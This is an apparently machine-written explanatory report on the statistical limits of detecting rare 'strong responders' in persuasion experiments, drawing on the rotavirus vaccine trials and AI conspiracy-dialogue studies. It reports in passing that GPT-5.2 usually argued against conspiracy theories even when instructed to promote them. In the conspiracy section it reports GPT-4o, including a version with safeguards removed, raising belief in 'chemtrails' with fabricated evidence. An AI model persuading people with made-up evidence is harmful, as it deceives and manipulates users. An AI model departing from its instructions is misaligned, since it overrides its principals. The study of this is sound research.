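# Statistical limits of detecting rare strong responders in persuasion experiments

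## Strong responders, rare rates and what an experiment measures

A persuasion experiment tests whether a message, an advertisement or a conversation changes what people believe or do. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm receives the persuasive treatment, the control arm receives nothing or something neutral, and both then answer the same questions, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the difference between the arms' mean answers estimates the treatment's average effect.

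*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the usual effect sizes. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Compared with that control, AI shifted agreement by about 13.9 points on average, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

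An average of 13.9 points is compatible with very different individual effects. Nearly everyone might shift by 10 or 15 points, or most people might barely move while a minority moves a great deal. In either case, the conversation could also move one person in ten thousand by 60 points, which would add 0.006 points to the average. The 95% confidence intervals that Hackenburg and colleagues give for their human persuaders extend about 1.5 points to either side of the estimate, more than two hundred times that contribution, so the average is far too imprecise to detect such an effect.

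Whether an experiment could find these people in some other way depends on how many people it treats and on what researchers can observe about any one participant, which is less than one might think.

### What a treatment does to one person

Suppose a woman may or may not have a conversation with an AI system. Y(1) is the belief she would report after the conversation, and Y(0) is the belief she would report at the same moment without it. These two numbers are her potential outcomes. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the notation to Neyman's work of 1923. Her individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects over everyone in question, and a conditional average treatment effect is the mean over people who share a measured trait, such as an age group.

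A strong responder is a person whose outcome the treatment changes by more than a chosen large amount, such as 50 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The definition depends on the size of the change, not on whether the person switches sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of the people who began opposed to a stance ended up supporting it after talking with AI, but that figure counts a move from 45 to 55 the same as a move from 5 to 95. The scale also limits how large a change can be, since someone who would otherwise answer 70 cannot rise by more than 30.

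The notation relies on two assumptions. The first is that one person's outcome does not depend on who else receives the treatment, which fails if participants talk to each other. The second is that the treatment is one well-defined thing. "A conversation with an AI" may not meet this second assumption, since Hackenburg and colleagues alone used six different models, and a person might respond strongly to one of them but not to another.

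Six imaginary people show how the definitions fit together.

| Person | Age | Belief without the conversation, Y(0) | Belief with it, Y(1) | Individual effect | Arm | Belief the researcher sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | under 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | treated | 20 |
| Ben | under 40 | 45 | 45 | 0 | control | 45 |
| Carla | under 40 | 30 | 90 | 60 | treated | 90 |
| David | 40 or over | 55 | 55 | 0 | control | 55 |
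| Elif | 40 or over | 70 | 70 | 0 | control | 70 |
| Farah | 40 or over | 90 | 90 | 0 | treated | 90 |

The average treatment effect is 10 points and the conditional average effect for people under 40 is 20 points, but nobody moves by either amount. Carla is the only strong responder. Subgroup results therefore do not reveal individual effects, and they can mislead even about direction. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) shows that when the treatment's effect depends on an unmeasured trait, one person's effect may have the opposite sign to the average for people with the same measured traits. Causal forests, the machine-learning method discussed with the voter dialogue experiments, also estimate averages, though for much narrower groups.

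The researcher sees only the last column of the table. Carla and Farah both appear there as treated people who answered 90, so their answers don't distinguish them. Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Athey and Imbens use the phrase in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) when explaining why researchers need many people to learn about a causal effect at all. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) allows an exception for identical twins, one treated and one not, if only the treatment makes their outcomes differ, but persuasion researchers rarely have comparable pairs.

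The average survives the problem. In the table the treated people average 66.7 and the controls 56.7, which gives back the true effect of 10 exactly. (That is luck in so small a group. With random assignment the estimate is right on average over all the ways the draw could fall, and close to right in a large sample.)

The number of strong responders does not survive it, and a larger sample alone does not help. Suppose the researchers somehow knew both complete lists of beliefs: 20, 30, 45, 55, 70 and 90 without the conversation, and 20, 45, 55, 70, 90 and 90 with it. They still would not know which number in one list belongs with which number in the other. If the lowest goes with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, then the six people move by 0, 15, 10, 15, 20 and 0 points. The average is still 10, but now there is no strong responder at all. The mean of the differences equals the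 difference of the means however one matches the lists, and a count of people who move by more than 50 points has no such property. (Quantile treatment effects, which the UK political persuasion experiments illustrate, compare the two lists rank by rank, and so they have this same gap.)

### Why a before-and-after change is not enough

Most persuasion studies also ask about the belief beforehand. If Carla answered 30 before the conversation and 90 after, she would stand out, but the 60-point change may not be her individual effect.

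Ding uses a headache to show why comparing a person before and after treatment doesn't reveal the treatment's effect on that person. Someone with a headache takes an aspirin, and the headache goes away. The same person at two moments counts as two experimental units, each with two potential outcomes, and we observe only one outcome for each. The headache might have gone away anyway. Concluding that the aspirin worked requires assuming that nothing would have changed without it, an assumption Ding calls strong and fundamentally untestable. The problem is if anything worse for beliefs measured on a 0 to 100 scale, because people misread questions, change their minds for unrelated reasons or slip with the slider. The background rate is how often a large change occurs without the treatment, and it matters a lot in the rotavirus vaccine trials.

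The meaning of "responder" is a further complication. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that the effect on the same person can vary over time and between repetitions of a study, and can be partly random even within one repetition. They split a measured outcome into what the observed traits explain, lasting differences between people that those traits don't explain, differences between runs of the study, randomness on the occasion, and measurement error. These parts generally cannot be separated using data from a single trial.

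"One in ten thousand" may mean that one person in ten thousand would respond strongly to such a conversation whenever it took place. It may also mean that anyone could respond strongly, about once in every ten thousand conversations. If each person has one conversation, the expected number of strong responses is the same under both readings. The readings differ when people have many conversations. Under the second, if conversations are independent, someone who has a hundred persuasive conversations has about a 1% chance of at least one strong response.

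### The chance that a sample contains a strong responder

Set aside for now the difficulty of recognising anybody, and suppose that strong responders wore badges. Let p be their share of the population, and let researchers treat n people drawn from it independently. One treated person is not a responder with probability 1 − p. All n of them are non-responders with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that the treated group contains at least one strong responder is therefore

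1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a study that treats 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one strong responder. Treating 10,000 people raises that chance to 63%. Groups of that size contain one strong responder on average, but some contain two or three and 37% contain none. To reach a 95% chance, researchers must treat about 30,000 people.

The same formula, run backwards, says what an empty result means. Suppose a study treats n people and finds no strong responder. Some rates are now hard to believe, because at those rates an empty result would have been a surprise. The usual convention draws the line at the rate for which it would happen only 5% of the time:

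(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If an event occurs in none of n people, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 divided by n.

| Treated people | Chance of at least one strong responder, if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | 95% upper limit on the rate, if none appears |
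| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 333 |
| 2,000 | 18% | 1 in 667 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

The rule became known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended it for n above 30, and it is almost exact for samples in the thousands. With 1,000 people, the rule gives a limit of 0.3%, and the exact limit is 0.299%.

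The rule can be misapplied. It assumes that the researchers sample people independently, that those people represent the population in question, and that the researchers would recognise every responder without error.

Only treated people count toward n, since control participants who never talked with the AI could not have responded to it. The fourth experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which each person took part once and could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, analysed 2,888 people, of whom 1,528 talked with AI. The chance that those 1,528 included at least one person from a one-in-ten-thousand group is 14%. Using all 2,888 in the formula would overstate it as 25%.

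Another problem is that conversations with the same person may not be independent. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations but only 6,923 participants, because many people returned for further sessions. If a study of that size found no strong responders, dividing 3 by the number of conversations would give an upper limit on their rate of about 1 in 6,300. But if strong response is a lasting trait, a fourth conversation with the same unresponsive person adds very little information, and the limit should be closer to 3 divided by the number of people, or about 1 in 2,300. Both limits are too low, because the totals include control conversations and conversations with human persuaders.

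### From rates to numbers of people

Even a low rate can mean many people when the audience is large. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 1.2 million of those users, and 1 in 10,000 would be 120,000.

These products are rough upper limits, because not every user encounters a persuasion attempt. The rate in an experiment applies to people who have just spent 15 minutes with a system instructed to change their minds, which is very different from asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. If one user in ten had a comparable conversation, and the experiment's rate carried over to it, the 120,000 would fall to 12,000. But if the rate describes occasions rather than people, the number of people with at least one strong response grows with every further persuasive conversation. Converting the rate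 into a number of people properly requires knowing how often such conversations take place.

A study that treats 3,000 people and finds no strong responder has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. In a population of 1.2 billion, that means up to 1.2 million people, and it is easy to start planning as if there were 1.2 million, even though the study has only failed to rule out that many. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a 95% bound chosen for caution may backfire when it is used in further calculations.

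They themselves prefer a Bayesian approach, in which researchers state beforehand which rates seem plausible and why, and then revise that view using the data. They add that priors meant to express no information can lead to conflicting estimates, which is easy to check. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, zero responders among 3,000 people gives an expected rate of about 1 in 3,000. With the Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, the same data give about 1 in 6,000. Among 1.2 billion people, the choice of prior alone changes the expected number of responders from about 400,000 to about 200,000.

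### Three ways to miss a strong responder

The simplest way for an experiment to miss strong responders is to have none in its sample. The formula describes this limit, which researchers with more money can overcome, at least in principle, by treating more people.

A strong responder may also be in the sample without the researchers recognising her. Carla and Farah both score 90, and Carla's change of 60 points could be mistaken for that of somebody who misread the first question. If a questionnaire catches only half of the real responders, researchers need 60,000 people instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of catching one. False alarms are a bigger problem. If one treated person in a hundred shows a change that large for reasons unrelated to the conversation, and real responders occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there are about a hundred false alarms for each real responder. The rule of three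 no longer applies, because the count is never zero. Adding participants adds false alarms at the same rate, so the researchers have to compare counts between arms, with enough statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) to detect one extra case for every hundred false alarms.

The last possibility is that the sample leaves out strong responders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, and they acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. They also excluded participants who failed an engagement check. In each experiment, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants who had been matched with a partner never gave a final answer. This dropout rate is ordinary for online research and does little harm to an average, but it amounts to at least 350 people in every 10,000, and a single person badly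 shaken by the conversation could easily be one of them.

Differences in who joins survey panels can greatly reduce the chance of including a strong responder. Suppose 1% of users are unusually susceptible, 1 in 100 of them respond strongly, and nobody else responds. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. If susceptible people join panels at a tenth of the rate of other users, the rate inside the panel is about 1 in 100,000. A study that treats 30,000 volunteers then has a 26% chance of including a strong responder, rather than the 95% calculated from the overall rate. If susceptible people never join panels, even a study that treated 300,000 volunteers would include no strong responders.

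## The rotavirus vaccine trials: detecting a harm of about one in ten thousand

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In August 1998, US regulators licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield. Within a year, doctors had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Investigators later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, which is close to the rate used in the examples so far.

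### The trials before licensing

*Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the early counts. In 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself.

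The groups differed by about 2.8 cases per 10,000. This is larger than the harm investigators eventually estimated, but it was not statistically significant. With six cases in total, a rough 95% confidence interval extends from 3 fewer cases per 10,000 to 9 more. The review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that researchers had not designed these trials to assess the risk. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and official advisers recommended watching for it.

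RotaShield may not have caused any of the five cases. All of them followed a second or third dose, whereas the later investigations found the largest increase after the first. If the vaccine caused one case per 10,000 infants, the chance that it caused at least one among 7,000 was about 50%. Doctors usually cannot identify the cause of an individual case, so they could not have distinguished a case caused by the vaccine from the others.

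### How surveillance found the harm

After licensing, reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which is passive. Doctors and families can report any illness that follows a vaccination, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, but nobody searches hospitals for cases.

The number of reports was not alarming in itself. In CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from July 1999, the agency compared it with New York hospital records from before the vaccine, which showed 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years (an infant-year is one infant followed for one year). Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. The weeks following those doses add up to about 29,000 infant-years, in which 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance. VAERS had received 11. But doctors do not report every case, so the true number could have been much higher. The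 timing looked more suspicious, since 12 of the 15 reported infants fell ill within a week of a dose. (Doctors may also be readier to blame a vaccine given a few days ago than one given two months ago, which would produce some clustering in any voluntary system.)

CDC then checked records that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, infants vaccinated in the previous week had 5.7 times the intussusception rate of unvaccinated infants, after adjustment for age. The 95% confidence interval was wide (0.7 to 50) because only three vaccinated infants there had developed the condition at any time. Minnesota's records showed a similar rate in the week after a dose. CDC acknowledged that neither study had adequate power but still recommended postponing vaccination, since three weak sources of evidence were consistent and the next rotavirus season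 was at least four months away in most of the country.

Much stronger evidence came from a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have an illness with those of people who don't. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, used medical records from 19 states to compare 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born in the same hospitals. Overall, 17.2% of the ill infants and 12.8% of the healthy ones had received RotaShield. But 3 to 14 days after a first dose, vaccination multiplied the odds of intussusception by 21.7 (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). The researchers estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

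Starting from the cases saved a lot of work, because at New York's rate, researchers would have needed about 840,000 infant-years of follow-up to see 429 cases.

### What a background rate does

A randomised trial has to find the extra cases by comparing two counts, and both counts vary by chance. Let p₀ be the rate in the control arm, p₁ the rate in the treated arm, and n the number of people in each arm. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

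√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n).

At the 5% significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that happening, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

For an excess of 1 in 10,000, the background rate makes a huge difference.

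| Background rate | People needed per arm | Expected control cases | Expected extra cases in the treated arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 1,650 | 165 |
| 1% | 15.6 million | 156,000 | 1,560 |

In the top row, the treatment doubles the number of cases, and 24 extra cases are enough to detect the effect reliably. In the bottom row, the treatment raises the number by only 1%, and researchers need over 1,500 extra cases because chance alone typically moves the difference between two counts of about 156,000 by more than 500. When the background rate is much larger than the excess, the required sample size grows in proportion to the background rate, and halving the excess roughly quadruples it.

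Researchers can lower the background by shortening the period in which they count cases. Intussusception unrelated to the vaccine occurs throughout infancy, so a week contains about a fiftieth as many of those cases as a year. If the cases the vaccine causes all fall within one week, counting only that week removes nearly all of the background without missing any of them. The next table applies the formula to an excess of 1 in 10,000 and a background of 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years.

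| Period in which cases count | Background cases per 10,000 infants | Infants needed per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 5.0 | 863,000 |
| 102 days, covering several weeks after each of three doses | 1.4 | 298,000 |
| 7 days after each of three doses | 0.29 | 124,000 |
| 7 days after the first dose only | 0.10 | 94,000 |

(The last figures are approximate, because the formula works less well when it predicts only one or two control cases.)

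Too short a window increases the number of infants a trial needs. If half of the vaccine's cases occur outside the week after the first dose, the excess within that week falls to 1 in 20,000, and the trial needs about 217,000 infants per arm, more than if it had counted the week after every dose. Researchers therefore need to know roughly when the harm occurs, and by 2001 the manufacturers of new rotavirus vaccines had learned this from RotaShield.

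### How the later trials worked

Merck tested its vaccine, RotaTeq, in about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. The main outcome was intussusception within 42 days of any of the three doses, with a separate check on the first 7 days. Trial staff contacted parents on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose. A committee that did not know which infants had received the vaccine judged every possible case against written clinical, X-ray, surgical and pathology criteria. Staff completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

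After each confirmed case, an independent safety board learned which arm the infant was in. It could recommend stopping the trial once the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk (the rate in vaccinated infants divided by the rate in placebo infants) lay entirely above 1. With no placebo cases, it would take six vaccine cases to cross that boundary. The board also compared vaccine cases from the week after a dose with placebo cases from the full 42 days, adjusting for the difference in time. On that comparison, three vaccine cases and no placebo cases would be enough. Merck deliberately did not correct for repeated checking, which made the trial easier to stop whether or not the vaccine was harmful. In simulations, a vaccine with no added risk had a 6% chance of crossing a boundary.

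To end the trial successfully, Merck also needed the upper end of the confidence interval for the relative risk to be no higher than 10. The planners expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants, and with eight cases the trial would meet this criterion only if no more than four were in the vaccine group. Merck could add groups of 10,000 infants, up to a total of 100,000, until the result met the criterion, and it added one.

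Heyse and colleagues also simulated a vaccine with RotaShield's published pattern of risk. Their trial would have had an 85% or 91% probability of crossing a safety boundary, depending on which CDC analysis supplied the pattern. The trial had only 35,000 infants per arm, compared with the 298,000 in the table above, so the simulated harm was probably well above 1 in 10,000. Multiplying a background rate of 50 per 100,000 infant-years by 21.7 for 12 days produces about 3.4 extra cases per 10,000 infants, and the formula gives a sample size of only about 42,000 per arm for an excess that large. The separate check on the first week would also have raised the probability of crossing a boundary. Murphy and colleagues estimated a smaller absolute harm, probably because real infants are at lower risk when they receive their first dose than this background rate implies.

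GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix, which requires two doses, in 63,225 infants in Latin America and Finland, and counted cases within 31 days of either dose. According to Kou's *Statistical Review and Evaluation* (2008), written for the US Food and Drug Administration, the company had assumed a background rate of 3 cases per 100,000 infants during the observation period and aimed to rule out an excess of more than 2 per 10,000. But by May 2004 the combined rate in the two arms was between 2 and 4 per 10,000, roughly ten times the assumed rate. At the assumed rate, a 90% confidence interval around a difference of zero would have extended about 0.7 per 10,000 in each direction. At the observed rates it extended 1.9 to 2.7, so the trial could easily fail to rule out the excess even if the vaccine caused no extra cases.

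The company raised the limit from 2 to 6 per 10,000 during the trial, before anyone had revealed which infants were in which arm. The FDA's reviewer accepted the change because the trial's independent monitoring committee had approved it. Still, the new limit reflected what a sample of that size could show. It was at least three times the harm that CDC attributed to RotaShield, so a vaccine as harmful as RotaShield might well have met it.

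### What the results could exclude

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reports the RotaTeq trial, in which six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 placebo infants had intussusception within 42 days of a dose. After adjustment for the trial's stopping design, the relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Without that adjustment, a simple 95% interval for the difference in rates runs from about 1.6 fewer cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants to 2.2 more.

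For Rotarix, GlaxoSmithKline reported six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group. Kou counted seven in each group, because one vaccinated infant had symptoms on day 29 but wasn't diagnosed until day 31. On Kou's count, the interval for the difference runs from 2.6 fewer to 2.6 more cases per 10,000.

Neither interval excludes an excess of 1 in 10,000. The literature review *Childhood Intussusception* puts RotaShield's risk at exactly that figure and describes the two trials as having excluded a similar risk. This claim is too strong for the full windows, but it is easier to defend for the days when RotaShield was most dangerous. None of the 31,673 infants who received Rotarix developed intussusception from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, which gives an upper limit of 0.95 per 10,000 by the rule of three. The Rotarix trial could therefore narrowly exclude a harm of 1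 in 10,000 in those 12 days, but only because researchers already knew from RotaShield which days to examine.

Pooling more trials narrows the range. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combines 25 randomised trials with 200,594 participants and finds 11 cases of intussusception in the vaccine groups and 9 in the placebo groups within 31 days. Treating the trials as one gives an upper limit of about 1 extra case per 10,000.

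Later US surveillance found a smaller risk. The programme examined more than 1.2 million RotaTeq vaccinations, including 507,000 first doses, according to BioCentury's *RotaTeq regulatory update*. The Sentinel Initiative's *FDA approves required revised labeling* puts the risk at 1 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. A randomised trial would need about 2.3 million infants per arm to detect an excess of 1 in 100,000 in the week after a first dose. The original trials accurately reported finding no increased risk among their 70,000 infants, but they were too small to detect an excess this rare.

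### What carries over to persuasion

The sample sizes apply to any outcome researchers can count, including a change of 50 points on a belief scale. If 1% of control participants show such a change, detecting an excess of 1 in 10,000 requires 15.6 million people per arm, thousands of times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. If the background rate were 0.1% instead, each arm would need about 14 million fewer people. A stricter definition of a strong response may therefore help far more than recruiting more people, provided that it still includes most of the real responders.

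Shortening the window helps less with beliefs than with intussusception. Asking people again after 15 minutes instead of a month leaves less time for news or friends to change their minds. But people make mistakes in answering however little time has passed, so a shorter window does not reduce that part of the background. Persuasion researchers also have no earlier case like RotaShield to show them when strong responses are likely to occur. A strong response might appear at once, or only after weeks of thinking about the conversation.

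The vaccine trials also counted an outcome that was much easier to confirm. Radiologists confirmed all 15 of the RotaShield cases in the July 1999 report, and surgeons operated on eight of the infants. There are no agreed criteria for a change of belief, and no comparable test can confirm that a woman who moved from 30 to 90 really changed her mind. The 50-point cut-off is a choice, and lowering it to 40 could change the count a great deal. Parents in the vaccine trials also didn't know whether their infants had received the vaccine or the placebo, whereas people who have argued with a chatbot about immigration for 15 minutes know that they have, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want.

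Surveillance would be harder still. VAERS worked because a blocked bowel brings an infant to hospital, where a doctor can recognise the condition and ask about recent vaccinations. People whose political views have shifted don't go to a doctor about it, and they may be pleased with the change. There seems to be no comparable reporting system for beliefs. A case-control study would need a list of people who had changed their minds dramatically, reliable records of who had talked to which chatbot, and plenty of similar people who had not been exposed. RotaShield had reached fewer than 13% of infants in the areas that CDC investigated, which left a large unvaccinated group for comparison. A chatbot used by most of a population would leave a much smaller and probably less typical comparison group.

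## The conspiracy dialogue experiments: counting large changes of belief

Researchers can count the people who move a long way on a rating scale, even without a test for a real change of mind. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 US adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

### The design and the average effects

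Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI model condensed the theory into one sentence, which participants rated on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned half to a chatbot that argued for the theory and half to one that argued against it. Participants could send up to ten messages, and the median conversation in the first experiment lasted about five minutes. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

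The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in which further training had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by an average of 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it (10.1 to 14.1). The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment. In the third, an instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the average rise to 4.6 points, but the average fall was still 11.0 points.

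The fourth experiment compared newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 shifted belief by 16 to 25 points in the assigned direction. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief in that arm fell by 14.0 points.

### How many people moved by 40 points

Costello and colleagues also plotted exceedance curves, which show the share of people whose belief moved at least a given distance toward the chatbot's side. In the first experiment, 7% of the people who heard arguments for their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 16% of those who heard arguments against it. With about 546 people per arm, that is roughly 38 and 87 people. The average changes in the two arms were almost the same size, so they don't show this difference. The researchers interpret it to mean that arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might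 have some merit, whereas arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it more fully. They made this comparison after seeing the data, but the pattern appeared again in the fourth experiment.

Part of the difference may come from the scale. People can rise by 40 points only if they start at 60 or below, and can fall by 40 only if they start at 40 or above. The average starting rating was 55, and the reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11. If the starting ratings followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of people had room to rise by 40 points and nine-tenths had room to fall that far. Among people with enough room, the shares would be about 10% for rises and 18% for falls, so the scale explains only some of the gap. The scale matters even more for a higher cut-off, because only about a third of participants started low enough to rise by more than 50 points.

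One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated the idea 49. After GPT-4o argued for it with fabricated evidence, the rating rose to 99, almost the top of the scale. The researchers then gave everyone in that arm a second conversation that corrected the false claims, and this participant's rating fell to 10.

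The participant's messages had moved from tentative concern to a call to "stand up to people in power", which is some evidence that the 99 was not entered by mistake. The 10 is harder to interpret, because this person may have sincerely changed their mind twice in one sitting, or may have had no settled opinion and reported whatever the latest conversation supported. In the first two experiments, the corrections left people 3 to 6 points below their starting ratings on average. A 50-point rise that disappears after one more conversation also differs from a lasting conversion, even if both are real effects.

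### Why a large change may not be a large effect

The change in a person's ratings is the individual treatment effect plus anything else that made the second rating differ from the first. Rounding, for example, can turn a change of 32 points into one of 40, if someone whose confidence goes from 54 to 86 answers 50 and then 90. Someone who answers only 0, 50 or 100 on the slider can jump by 50 points after a fairly small change of mind.

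Misreading can cause larger errors. A small fraction of the AI-written sentences stated the official account instead of the conspiracy theory, and the researchers reversed those ratings before analysing them. The reversal gives the right score when people read the sentence carefully. Suppose a woman whose belief in the theory is 70 skims the sentence and answers 70, as if it stated the theory. Her answer becomes 30 after the reversal. The conversation raises her belief to 80, and this time she reads the sentence properly and answers 20, which becomes 80. The data show a rise of 50 points instead of the actual 10.

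Other participants pay hardly any attention. Costello and colleagues recruited through Cint, an online marketplace for survey respondents, and acknowledge that such marketplaces supply many inattentive people, bots and duplicates. They screened for these in several ways, but even a few that get through would distort a count of rare large changes. If 1% of participants start at 50 and place the second slider at random, a tenth of them will place it at 90 or above. This alone would make 0.1% of the arm appear to rise by at least 40 points, which is ten times a rate of 1 in 10,000.

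Selecting people because a measurement was high can also produce a change. Their next measurement tends to be lower because part of what made the first one high was error, an effect called regression to the mean. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the control group rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after talking with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs. Their ratings rose by 1.64 points on average across all the theories, but fell by 3.32 points for the theories that each person had initially rated above 50. Regression to the mean probably explains this fall, since there is no obvious reason why conversations on these topics would weaken only the beliefs that people initially endorsed.

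The 2026 experiments instead selected people from the middle of the scale. Some of those who answered 60 would normally answer 85, and others would normally answer 30. On the second rating they tend to return to their usual answers, so the ratings spread out and large changes appear in both directions, though the average may hardly move. The screening may have added to this, because applicants whose descriptions did not sound uncertain received feedback and one more attempt, and some of them may have learned to sound unsure.

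### The missing control arm

A control arm would show how often large changes occur without persuasion, but none of the four 2026 experiments had one. Costello and colleagues explain that control participants in earlier studies of this kind barely changed their beliefs. Their main example is the 2024 study, which had the same basic design, except that participants chose a theory they already believed and the AI only argued against it. In two experiments, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than a neutral conversation did. Control participants' belief in their chosen theory fell by about 1% and 3% of its starting level.

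This supports the 2026 averages to within a couple of points, but not the counts of large changes. If belief rises by 40 points in ten of a thousand control participants and falls by 40 in ten others, the average change is zero even though 2% of the group changed by 40 points.

For control participants, the 2024 article reports averages and one figure relevant to large changes. After the conversation in its first experiment, 2.4% of the control group rated their chosen theory below 50, compared with 27.4% of the treated group. The control figure represents about seven of 310 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9% to 4.6%. Everyone had started at 50 or above, with an average of about 84. The figure doesn't measure the rate of 40-point changes, because it includes a person who went from 52 to 48 but not one who went from 100 to 55.

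The comparison does show that the treatment affected many people. Whatever the pattern of individual responses, at least about 25% of participants would have ended below 50 after the debunking conversation but not after a neutral one. This percentage does not measure how far their beliefs moved.

These figures come from the original article, which has since needed correction. According to a notice that *Science* published in 2026, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The main finding seems secure. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent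 experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand updated their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. The corrected data have screened samples of 748 and 1,346 people and still show an average reduction in belief of about 20%.

The archive includes control participants' ratings before and after the conversation, so anyone can calculate how many moved by 40 points. If both experiments assigned 40% of people to the control group, as the first did, there would be about 840 controls. If eight of them moved that far, the estimated rate would be about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 1.9%.

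That rate might not apply to the 2026 experiments. The 2024 participants mostly believed their theories firmly and came from a panel with a better reputation for attentiveness. People who are unsure about a theory probably give less stable ratings, so error may produce large changes more often among them. A control arm in the same experiment avoids the problem and is practical to include. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on beliefs about recent events. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the study had 1,514 participants and that a third group discussed cats and dogs.

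The existing arms could partly replace the missing one. If a chatbot argues against a theory and a participant's belief in it rises by 40 points, the rise is probably due to error, unless the arguments backfired. But counting such cases would understate how often errors of 40 points occur, because a person whose belief really fell by 12 points would need an upward error of 52 to appear 40 points higher.

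### How ordinary effects can look like strong responses

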